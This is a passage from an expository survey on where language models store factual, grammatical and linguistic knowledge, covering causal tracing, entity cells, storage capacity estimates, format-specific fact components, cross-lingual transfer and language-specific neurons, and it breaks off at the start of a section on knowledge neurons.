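Tokens often have no meaning of their own. Llama-2-7B, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, information about the individual tokens quickly fades at the last token of such words and of names like "Neil Young". This suggests that the models replace the pieces with a representation of the whole. In *From Tokens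 to Words* (2024), researchers could usually decode the full word from its last token after three to five layers. Some words took up to 15 layers, and 23 per cent of the multi-token words could not be decoded at any layer.

Causal tracing finds that early attention has a strong effect in GPT-J, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) says this is probably because attention has to combine the pieces of the subject's name. When the researchers froze attention at the subject's last token, the results suggested that attention contributed little to recalling facts about the subject once the model had recognised the name.

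Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. They applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and looked at the 50 highest-ranked words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token cut the share by about 88 per cent in GPT-2 XL, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. The logit lens is only approximate in early layers, but the difference between the two interventions is large enough to support the view that MLP layers play a leading role.

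At this point the subject's vector contains many attributes, and the model must still select the one that answers the prompt. Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to other tokens, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the remaining tokens, which state the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") first and then use it to select from the subject's attributes. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work has isolated the relation at the final position and transplanted it into other prompts, which supports this order.

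The model selects the answer mainly through attention. In 68.2 per cent of the prompts, attention in at least one layer of GPT-2 XL wrote an update to the final position that ranked the model's eventual answer first, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. Before the selection, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the readout of the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent attribute.

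Like MLP layers, some attention heads appear to store facts rather than only move them. Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer in 30.2 per cent of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3 per cent of such cases in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads.

### Several partial mechanisms add up

Chughtai and colleagues looked more closely at what reaches the final position, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. One of their prompts was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head directly raised the score of each possible answer, and separated what the head had read from the subject from what it had read from the relation. They found four mechanisms:

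- *Subject heads* read the subject and raise its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- *Relation heads* read the relation and raise many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- *MLP layers* at the final position mostly raise many answers that fit the relation.

None of these has to find the answer alone. The following scores are invented to show how the sum can.

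| Mechanism | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the subject heads cannot separate Italy from Rome, and the relation heads cannot separate Italy from Spain. With the totals as scores, Italy gets a probability of about 91 per cent.

Subject heads promote the same attributes even when the prompt is about a different one. For example, one subject head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. This helps explain why wrong answers related to the subject often rank highly. Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that these one-way lookups partly explain the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" tend to fail on "B is A". Their data set was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer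 as correct if it was among the model's top ten, so the proportions could differ on a broader set of facts.

Separate contributions also add up when a model recalls a fact that changes over time, such as who led a country in a given year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identified two routes by which the year affects the answer in four open models. In one, the year changes the representation of the subject before attention reads it. In the other, the final position reads the year directly, and MLP layers there turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes for most prompts, and the two contributions added up.

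### How well the account fits newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on several model families. Early MLP layers had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, but early attention had larger effects in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They conclude that the Qwen-based models store facts in early attention layers. The evidence for this is mixed. Switching off attention outputs altogether supported the conclusion, but keeping the most important of these layers corrupted barely reduced the effect. As in GPT-J, some of the effect could also come from assembling the subject's name.

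In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested the enrichment step on 2,000 prompts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's vector after a given layer into all later layers, so that it could not change further. On average, the models could still answer correctly when the vector stopped changing after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. This agrees with the older finding that enrichment ends fairly early.

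However, the process was less orderly than described. Several layers were usually necessary, and they were often not consecutive. The finished vector was also not always enough. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it only to the later layers and gave the earlier layers information about a different subject, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of prompts and Qwen on 56.1 per cent. In those cases, other positions needed information from the subject before its vector was complete, so enrichment and extraction can overlap.

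### Entity cells

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one particular person. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched for the equivalent in language models, which it calls entity cells. These are MLP neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama, whatever the prompt asks about it. The search covered 200 well-known people, places, organisations and works in seven models from five families.

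For each entity they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation against 399 general prompts, which gives a value $z$, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. The stability score for neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$S_{\ell j} = \frac{\big(\text{mean of } z_{\ell j}\big)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z_{\ell j} + \epsilon}$$

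where both statistics are taken across the prompts about one entity, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron's two values are 8 and 10, the mean is 9, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 16 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 7, so its score is only about 12. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate cell.

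In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99 per cent of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5. Many of them responded to more than one way of writing a name. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell, "FBI" and its full name shared another, and so did "Paris" in several scripts. But some cells were less specific. In the published list, Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy, so the last word of a name may sometimes determine which cell ranks first.

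Yona and colleagues then tested whether the cells affect recall. To suppress a cell, they multiplied its activation by factors down to −3. Suppressing Obama's cell reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression substantially damaged recall of the matching entity without destabilising the model. At a factor of −3, a cell subtracts three times what it would normally add, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. The test therefore shows that recall is sensitive to these cells, but is weaker evidence that recall requires them.

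In the activation test, the researchers did the reverse. They replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave the X position an average entity vector, and activated one cell. They used 109 questions for which the model ranked a correct answer among its top five next tokens when the real name was present. Activating the right cell brought a correct answer into the top five for 63.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 1.8 per cent when they used the average vector alone or activated another entity's cell. Activating one cell worked almost as well as activating several. The 63.3 per cent is probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, but the gap to the controls is very large.

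The causal evidence is much weaker in the other models. The table below shows how many of the 200 entities passed each test. Here an entity passed the activation test if its cells restored at least 30 per cent of the answer's usual probability and clearly beat the controls.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
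| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top cells were also spread over more layers and tended to lie deeper. Suppressing a cell in OLMo-7B also damaged recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B had early cells too, but their effects were less consistent than in Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but it is so closely related to the base model that this adds little evidence about other models. All the entities were famous, and Yona and colleagues used only two prompts for each. The evidence therefore supports single-neuron access well for many famous entities in one model, but it remains uncertain whether this is a general mechanism.

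### Why early cells and middle-layer peaks can both be right

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL found that MLP layers had the strongest effects in the middle of the model, much deeper than most entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. Both findings can hold because they concern different steps. An early cell may help the model identify the subject as Barack Obama. Later MLP layers can then use that identity to add his attributes, such as his party and birthplace. Restoring middle MLP outputs in a corrupted run puts the attributes back directly, even if the model never identified the subject.

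When Meng and colleagues froze the later MLP layers, restoring the subject's vector helped only at higher layers, which supports this order. The subject's vector at early layers therefore seems to identify the subject without yet containing the answer.

The explanation still combines results from different models and methods. Hochman and colleagues also looked for a separate identification step by testing whether they could decode the subject's full name from its vector at the necessary layers. They could do so in only 12.9 per cent of cases in Llama and 9.1 per cent in Qwen3. The models may represent identity in a form that this test misses, or they may often retrieve an attribute without first forming a complete representation of the subject.

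### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated the total amount of factual knowledge that a model can hold. They trained models of up to 0.5 billion parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how much information the text contained. A university chosen from 300 options is worth $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits. If the model gives the right university a probability of one half, it is missing one bit and has learned about 7.2. They added up the learned bits and divided by the number of parameters:

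$$R = \frac{\text{bits of factual knowledge learned}}{\text{number of parameters}}$$

After the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, $R$ reached about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. Each biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name, so a model with 100 million parameters could store roughly four million biographies. By the same estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

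Real models may store much less than this. With only 100 exposures per fact, the ratio fell to about 1. At the same number of exposures, the capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold when seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to twofold.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) obtained a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They measured how well models memorised random token sequences, which contain no facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

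These figures are averages over the whole model, so they don't show where any fact is stored. If a university takes 8.2 bits to store, that does not mean it occupies four particular parameters. The average could be the same whether facts are stored in separate places or share most of their weights. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without any MLP layers. With 1,000 exposures, these models stored about as many bits per parameter as ordinary models, but with 100 exposures their capacity was lower by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can therefore store facts when a model has no MLP layers, but this does not show how an ordinary model divides its facts between attention and MLP layers.

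## Whether a fact has a single location

Elhelo and colleagues asked models about the same facts in several question formats. Their results count against the idea that a model stores each fact in a single record, as a database does, so that correcting the record would correct every answer. The results don't establish that a model keeps a separate copy for each format. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found are the strongest evidence for compact access to facts, but a cell identifies the subject, and finding one doesn't show whether every question about that subject draws on the same stored fact.

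### When a fact becomes available in each format

The first experiment followed 230 well-known facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through the training of OLMo-3-7B. It covered 105 checkpoints, including 100 from pre-training spaced about 14,000 steps apart. A fact counted as known in a format if the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing and averaged over ten phrasings, was above 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once it knew at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

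If all formats read from one store, a fact should be available in a new format as soon as the model knows it in some other format and is competent in the new one:

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\text{other formats}),\; E(t)\big)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model knows fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\text{other formats})$ is the first at which it knows $f$ in any other format, and $E(t)$ is the first at which it is competent in format $t$. Suppose the model can complete "The capital city of France is" by step 70,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. If both formats use a shared store, the model should be able to pick Paris from four options by step 99,000. If it cannot do so until step 300,000, the pair (capital of France, multiple choice) counts against a shared store.

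| Format | Model became competent | Facts available by the predicted checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | Step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | Step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choosing the wrong answer | Step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | Long-document stage | 65.3% |

Overall, the prediction failed for 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 pairs that could test it. For a larger OLMo model, with 32 billion parameters, the failure rate was 50.3 per cent. With a stricter cut-off of 0.8, the rate was 49.2 per cent for the smaller model and 33.5 per cent for the larger one.

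The test is demanding because it counts a fact that appears even one checkpoint late as a failure, and a model that has only just become competent in a format may still miss three-quarters of the facts. A model with a shared store could therefore fail often if it learns gradually how to use the store in each format. The result is stronger evidence against a shared store that becomes readable in a new format all at once than against one that becomes readable gradually.

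Elhelo and colleagues also found that the log-probability of a right answer depends on the particular combination of fact and format, beyond the separate effects of how well the model has learned the fact and how hard the format is. These combinations explained 23 per cent of the variance in the final model, up from about 10 per cent at the end of the main pre-training stage. Some of this could be a ceiling effect. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so a very well-learned fact has much less room to differ between formats than a weakly learned one.

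### Removing a fact from one format only

In the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues looked for the components behind each pair of fact and format, using the learned masks described earlier, which they adapted from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023). In their representative case, official languages in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B, switching off a pair's components cut accuracy on that pair by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 per cent. On prompts that hid the country's name, restoring only those components' activations recovered at least 69 per cent of the lost accuracy.

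These results rule out some simple explanations. If the mask had removed a single shared store, the model would have lost the fact in every format. If it had removed the mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions, for example, accuracy on other facts would have dropped too. If the model had stored fully interchangeable copies of the fact, it could have used another copy and kept its accuracy.

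However, a search that rewards separate subsets might find them even when all formats share one store. In this invented example, four neurons support one fact, and the model answers correctly if their contributions add up to at least 5.

| Neuron | Contribution to open question | Contribution to multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

Switching off neurons A and B lowers the total for the open question from 8 to 2, so the model fails. The total for multiple choice falls only from 8 to 6, so the model still succeeds. Restoring only A and B gives totals of 6 for the open question and 2 for multiple choice. A and B therefore pass every test for an open-question subset, and C and D pass every test for a multiple-choice subset, even though all four neurons support both formats.

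In a real model, the search can choose from hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the training objective penalises damage to other formats. Elhelo and colleagues reply that they tested the masks on phrasings and facts that the search had not used. This is good evidence that the masks did not just fit particular prompts, but neurons A and B would also pass on new phrasings. The objective also partly explains why the masks overlap so little. Without the rule against reusing components, neuron masks for the same fact had an overlap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers, so there may be a small shared core.

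Part of the disagreement is about what counts as storage. Elhelo and colleagues argue that any component specific to both a fact and a format already contains information about the fact, so they would probably call the invented case format-specific too. That is a reasonable use of the term, but a weaker claim than that the model has separate copies. A useful control would divide one format's phrasings into two arbitrary groups and search for a separate subset of components for each. If the groups separated as cleanly as the formats do, format would not explain the separation. Elhelo and colleagues propose a related experiment that would repeat the search within one format while excluding components already found.

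As before, the results cover only well-known triplets, and a mask may miss part of a fact's encoding.

### Recall, recognition and step-by-step reasoning

The masks separated some formats better than others. Elhelo and colleagues calculated an entanglement score, which is 0 if switching off a pair's components destroys only that pair's answer. The score averaged 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for formats in which it judges or chooses between given answers. True-or-false questions scored highest, at 0.25.

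The training data showed a similar divide. When the model already knew a fact in a format where it produces the answer, the fact was available in a new format by the predicted checkpoint in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the formats. When it knew the fact from choosing between answers, the range was 3 to 42 per cent. Both ranges exclude true-or-false questions as the new format, where the rates were higher. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. If so, some of the failures would occur even with a shared store, because a weak trace of a fact could be enough to recognise "Paris" among four cities but not to produce it.

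Asking a model to reason step by step before answering changes which components matter. On facts about which country a landmark is in, switching off Gemma-2-9B's components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. Switching off whichever other format's components did the most harm lowered accuracy by at most 8 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 11 to 31 per cent when it reasoned first.

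A plausible explanation is that the model writes the fact in its reasoning, using the components that produce answers, and then reads it back when choosing an option. This would give it another way to retrieve the fact when the usual one fails, but would also make it depend on more components. Damage also has more chances to cause an error in a longer answer, which may explain part of the second result. A later section covers whether training a model to reason improves its access to facts.

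### Different phrasings and redundant neurons

Rewording a prompt can change the apparent location of a fact even when the format stays the same. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and found that the effect peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of". The peak was at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 for a sentence calling the tower the city's most iconic structure. For the Space Needle, rewording moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are a few examples from a software demonstration, and Benz and colleagues note that the peaks tended to fall in a similar region. Meng and colleagues had already found that recall builds up over many layers, so a shift within that region is only weak evidence that the model stores the rephrased fact elsewhere.

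There is more systematic evidence for individual neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, used three attribution methods to find the knowledge neurons for several phrasings of each fact. They then calculated a consistency score:

$$CS = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one phrasing}}{\text{neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

If one phrasing gives neurons 1, 2 and 3, a second gives 1, 4 and 5, and a third gives 6, 7 and 8, only one of the eight neurons recurs, so the score is 1/8. In Llama 3 8B, 77 per cent of facts fell below the chosen consistency cut-off under all three methods. That share depends on the cut-off, but even the facts above the cut-off had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

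Chen and colleagues then set the weights of these neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, erasing the neurons found with one phrasing scored 0.34 out of 1 for removing the answer to that phrasing, but only 0.04 for other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the second score to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The variation across phrasings is therefore more than noise in the attribution scores, so keeping only the neurons that recur across phrasings, as Dai and colleagues did, leaves out many that matter for a particular prompt.

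Several groups of neurons may also support the same answer to the same prompt. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for such neurons, and *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to groups of any size. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by about 9 per cent on average, compared with about 56 per cent when all of them were suppressed.

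Their method is designed to select groups that can each support the answer, so these figures don't show how common such redundancy is. K-means, a standard clustering method, found groups with a much smaller contrast (34 and 39 per cent). The result is still relevant to the masks of Elhelo and colleagues, because if a fact has interchangeable groups within a single format, a mask has to include most of them to make the model fail.

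### Facts that contradict each other

A model may also learn two incompatible answers. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created this situation in *Where Knowledge Collides* by training four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the university attended. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

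According to the logit lens, both copies of GPT-2 XL grew steadily more certain of an answer until layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy without contradictions kept growing more certain, while the copy with them grew less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers. This suggests where the two answers start to compete for the output, but the model may store both in much earlier layers, where the logit lens is less reliable.

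Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the model from one answer to the other. For each conflict, they chose the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the answer the model had not given, and multiplied their outputs by five. This worked in 84 to 99 per cent of cases with invented people, but in only 48 to 78 per cent with facts about real people, places and events. For the real facts, more of the heads supported both answers, which would make it harder to strengthen one answer without the other.

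Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that resolve conflicts in general. Patching the heads that recurred in at least half of the conflicts changed the answer in 3 to 29 per cent of the real-world cases. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts, and that the stronger signal determines the answer. The evidence for this is indirect. In Qwen3-4B, patching the recurring heads changed 52 per cent of answers about invented people, so different conflicts may share some of the same mechanism. The interventions also left out MLP layers, where much of the recall seems to happen, and the conflicts came from fine-tuning rather than ordinary pre-training.

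### The same fact in two languages

A model that learns in English where someone was born may not be able to answer the same question in Greek. To study how this depends on the training text, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (*Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, 2025) trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on invented facts in two artificial languages. The models recalled nearly every fact in the language they had learned it in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent.

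The difference depended on whether a model represented the same fact similarly in both languages. Blum and colleagues measured this with a unification score:

$$U = \text{average over facts of } \frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the model's representations of one fact in the two languages, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is their average cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.9 within a language and 0.45 between languages, the score is 0.5. Across training runs, the score correlated with accuracy in the other language at 0.97. The two languages' representations either joined or separated early in training.

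Separation increased when the language revealed more about the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do. Adding facts that evened out these frequencies improved transfer between the languages, even when no fact appeared in both. Separation also increased when the model could more easily tell the languages apart. Writing one language in capitals and the other in lower case made this easier and worsened transfer. These interventions are good evidence of cause and effect in small models, but each language was only a set of sentence templates, and names and answers looked the same in both.

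Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ran a more realistic test. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. The model then chose between the right answer and four similar wrong ones. In Persian, it answered 39.9 per cent of the questions correctly when it knew the fact in English, and 24.4 per cent when it did not. Before the Persian training, the figures were 27.5 and 24.1 per cent, so the later gap is unlikely to exist only because some facts are easier to guess.

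Facts therefore transferred only partly. With the full Persian text, the model answered 59.7 per cent of the facts it knew in English. Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions barely transferred, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached about 46 to 51 per cent. The model had never seen the subjects' names in Persian, so it may have failed to connect a name with what it already knew. The failures therefore don't prove that the two languages have separate stores. When Oji and colleagues added the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell, possibly because the sentences were so repetitive.

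There is some evidence of shared components in large models. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two mixture-of-experts models the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more in languages where it answered correctly than in languages where it failed. They then switched off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts.

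| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random ones | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The experts therefore matter for particular questions, and often in several languages. Bandarkar and colleagues tested the experts in the same languages they had used to find them, so it is less clear how well the result extends to new languages. Switching off the experts in GLM-4.5-Air made only 69 of 381 questions unanswerable in every language. Some wrong answers also became correct, more often than chance variation between runs would explain, which suggests that the models can sometimes retrieve a fact in another way.

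The method works only for facts that a model knows in some languages and not others, and switching off experts was less effective for questions the model answered correctly in more than 80 per cent of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues caution that an expert may help retrieve a fact without storing it. Their results support the idea that retrieval is partly shared across languages, but the weak transfer into Persian shows that a model often cannot use in one language what it learned in another.

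## Where grammatical and commonsense knowledge is found

Researchers have done much less work on where models store grammar and common sense than on where they store facts, and much of the evidence comes from older models such as BERT and GPT-2. Grammar differs from facts in that one rule, such as verb agreement, applies to any subject.

### Grammar across BERT's layers

Traditional language software analysed a sentence in steps. It labelled the parts of speech, then worked out the sentence structure, then the meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT. Each probe saw only the vectors of the words in question and learned how much weight to give each layer:

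$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell} s_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell} \ell\, s_\ell$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is a word's vector after layer $\ell$, the weights $s_\ell$ add up to one, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. A probe that puts half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 8 has a centre of gravity of 6. The second measure is how much each layer improves the score as the probes can use one more layer at a time.

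Both measures put parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

This order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. After identifying it as the one being beaten, they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team.

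*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reviewed a similar claim, that surface features sit in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. It noted that only one of the semantic tasks behind that claim peaked at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle. According to *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023), linguistic information appears in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021) found that fine-tuning weakened, strengthened or preserved syntactic information depending on the task.

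### Neurons for particular languages

Instead of training probes, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that are active mainly in one language, and switched them off. For each neuron they measured $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which it is active. They then scaled these shares to add up to one, giving $p'_k$, and calculated the entropy:

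$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

For example, with three languages, a neuron that is active on 60 per cent of French tokens and never on Spanish or Chinese ones scores 0. A neuron that is equally active in French and Spanish but not in Chinese scores 0.69, and one that is equally active in all three scores 1.10. Tang and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language.

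In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this gave about 23,000 neurons, concentrated near the two ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000 and each of the last four had more than 1,000, but layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. English had 836 neurons, and each of the six other languages had about 5,000 to 6,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data.

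They switched off each language's neurons and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Some of the ratings were:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The neurons clearly matter, since switching off random ones did little. But they are less specific than their name implies, because switching off the Spanish neurons harmed French answers almost as much as switching off the French ones. This is partly due to the selection method, since a neuron that serves two languages can still have low entropy. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) makes this criticism, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code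 Language Models* (2025) adds that the results depend heavily on the chosen cut-offs.

It is also unclear how much these neurons have to do with grammar. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, probably because the two languages share characters. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. The Chinese parts were still largely grammatical, and the model had mainly lost the ability to stay in one writing system. This fits the thesis of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

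The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work that found units in many models that respond to language in general. The activity of these units matched recordings from the language regions of the human brain better than the activity of randomly chosen units did. The survey also reports that intervening on language-specific neurons did not reliably improve performance on two multilingual benchmarks for languages with little training data. Even when such neurons influence which language a model writes in, they may not control how well it understands that language.

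### A possible core region for language

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, searched the weights of LLaMA-2 for a region that all languages need. They continued training the model on text in six languages and estimated the importance of each weight $\theta_j$ as

$$I_j \approx \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

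which approximates how much the prediction error $\mathcal L$ would change if the weight were zero. They then set the top 3 per cent of weights to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity on Arabic rose from 6.8 to about 127,000. Removing the same number of random weights raised it only to 7.9. The other languages showed the same pattern, and removing just 1 per cent was enough to destroy the model's abilities in all 30 test languages.

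The evidence does not fully support Zhang and colleagues' description of this as a core region for linguistic competence. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. A perplexity of 127,000 is worse than that and suggests that the whole computation has broken down, not only the grammar. In the 13-billion-parameter model, resetting a single number in a rescaling step of an early layer raised perplexity from 5.9 to about 83,000, though that number is unlikely to contain the grammar of any language. Zhang and colleagues did show that the region still mattered when they left the few vector entries with the most extreme effects unchanged.

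Their recovery experiment also suggests that most linguistic knowledge lies outside this region. After zeroing the top 1 per cent of weights, they retrained the model on 2,000 samples of Chinese text, and English perplexity returned to about 14, close to its normal level. The Chinese samples could not have taught the model English, so its knowledge of English must largely have survived outside the region. When they froze those weights at zero, retraining on 200,000 Chinese samples restored the model's Chinese but left English perplexity above 5,000. The region therefore seems to be something the rest of the model needs in order to work, more than a store of linguistic knowledge.

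The evidence for a division between language and facts is weaker. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that a model's linguistic competence could improve without a matching gain in knowledge. They say this might mean that the model stores the two in separate regions.

### The method for finding fact neurons also finds grammar

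In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method that finds knowledge neurons works equally well on grammar, which it should not if those neurons are special stores of facts. In their main test, they applied the integrated-gradients method of Dai and colleagues to BERT, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". For each combination of determiner and noun, they placed the two words in 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons that scored highly across most of them.

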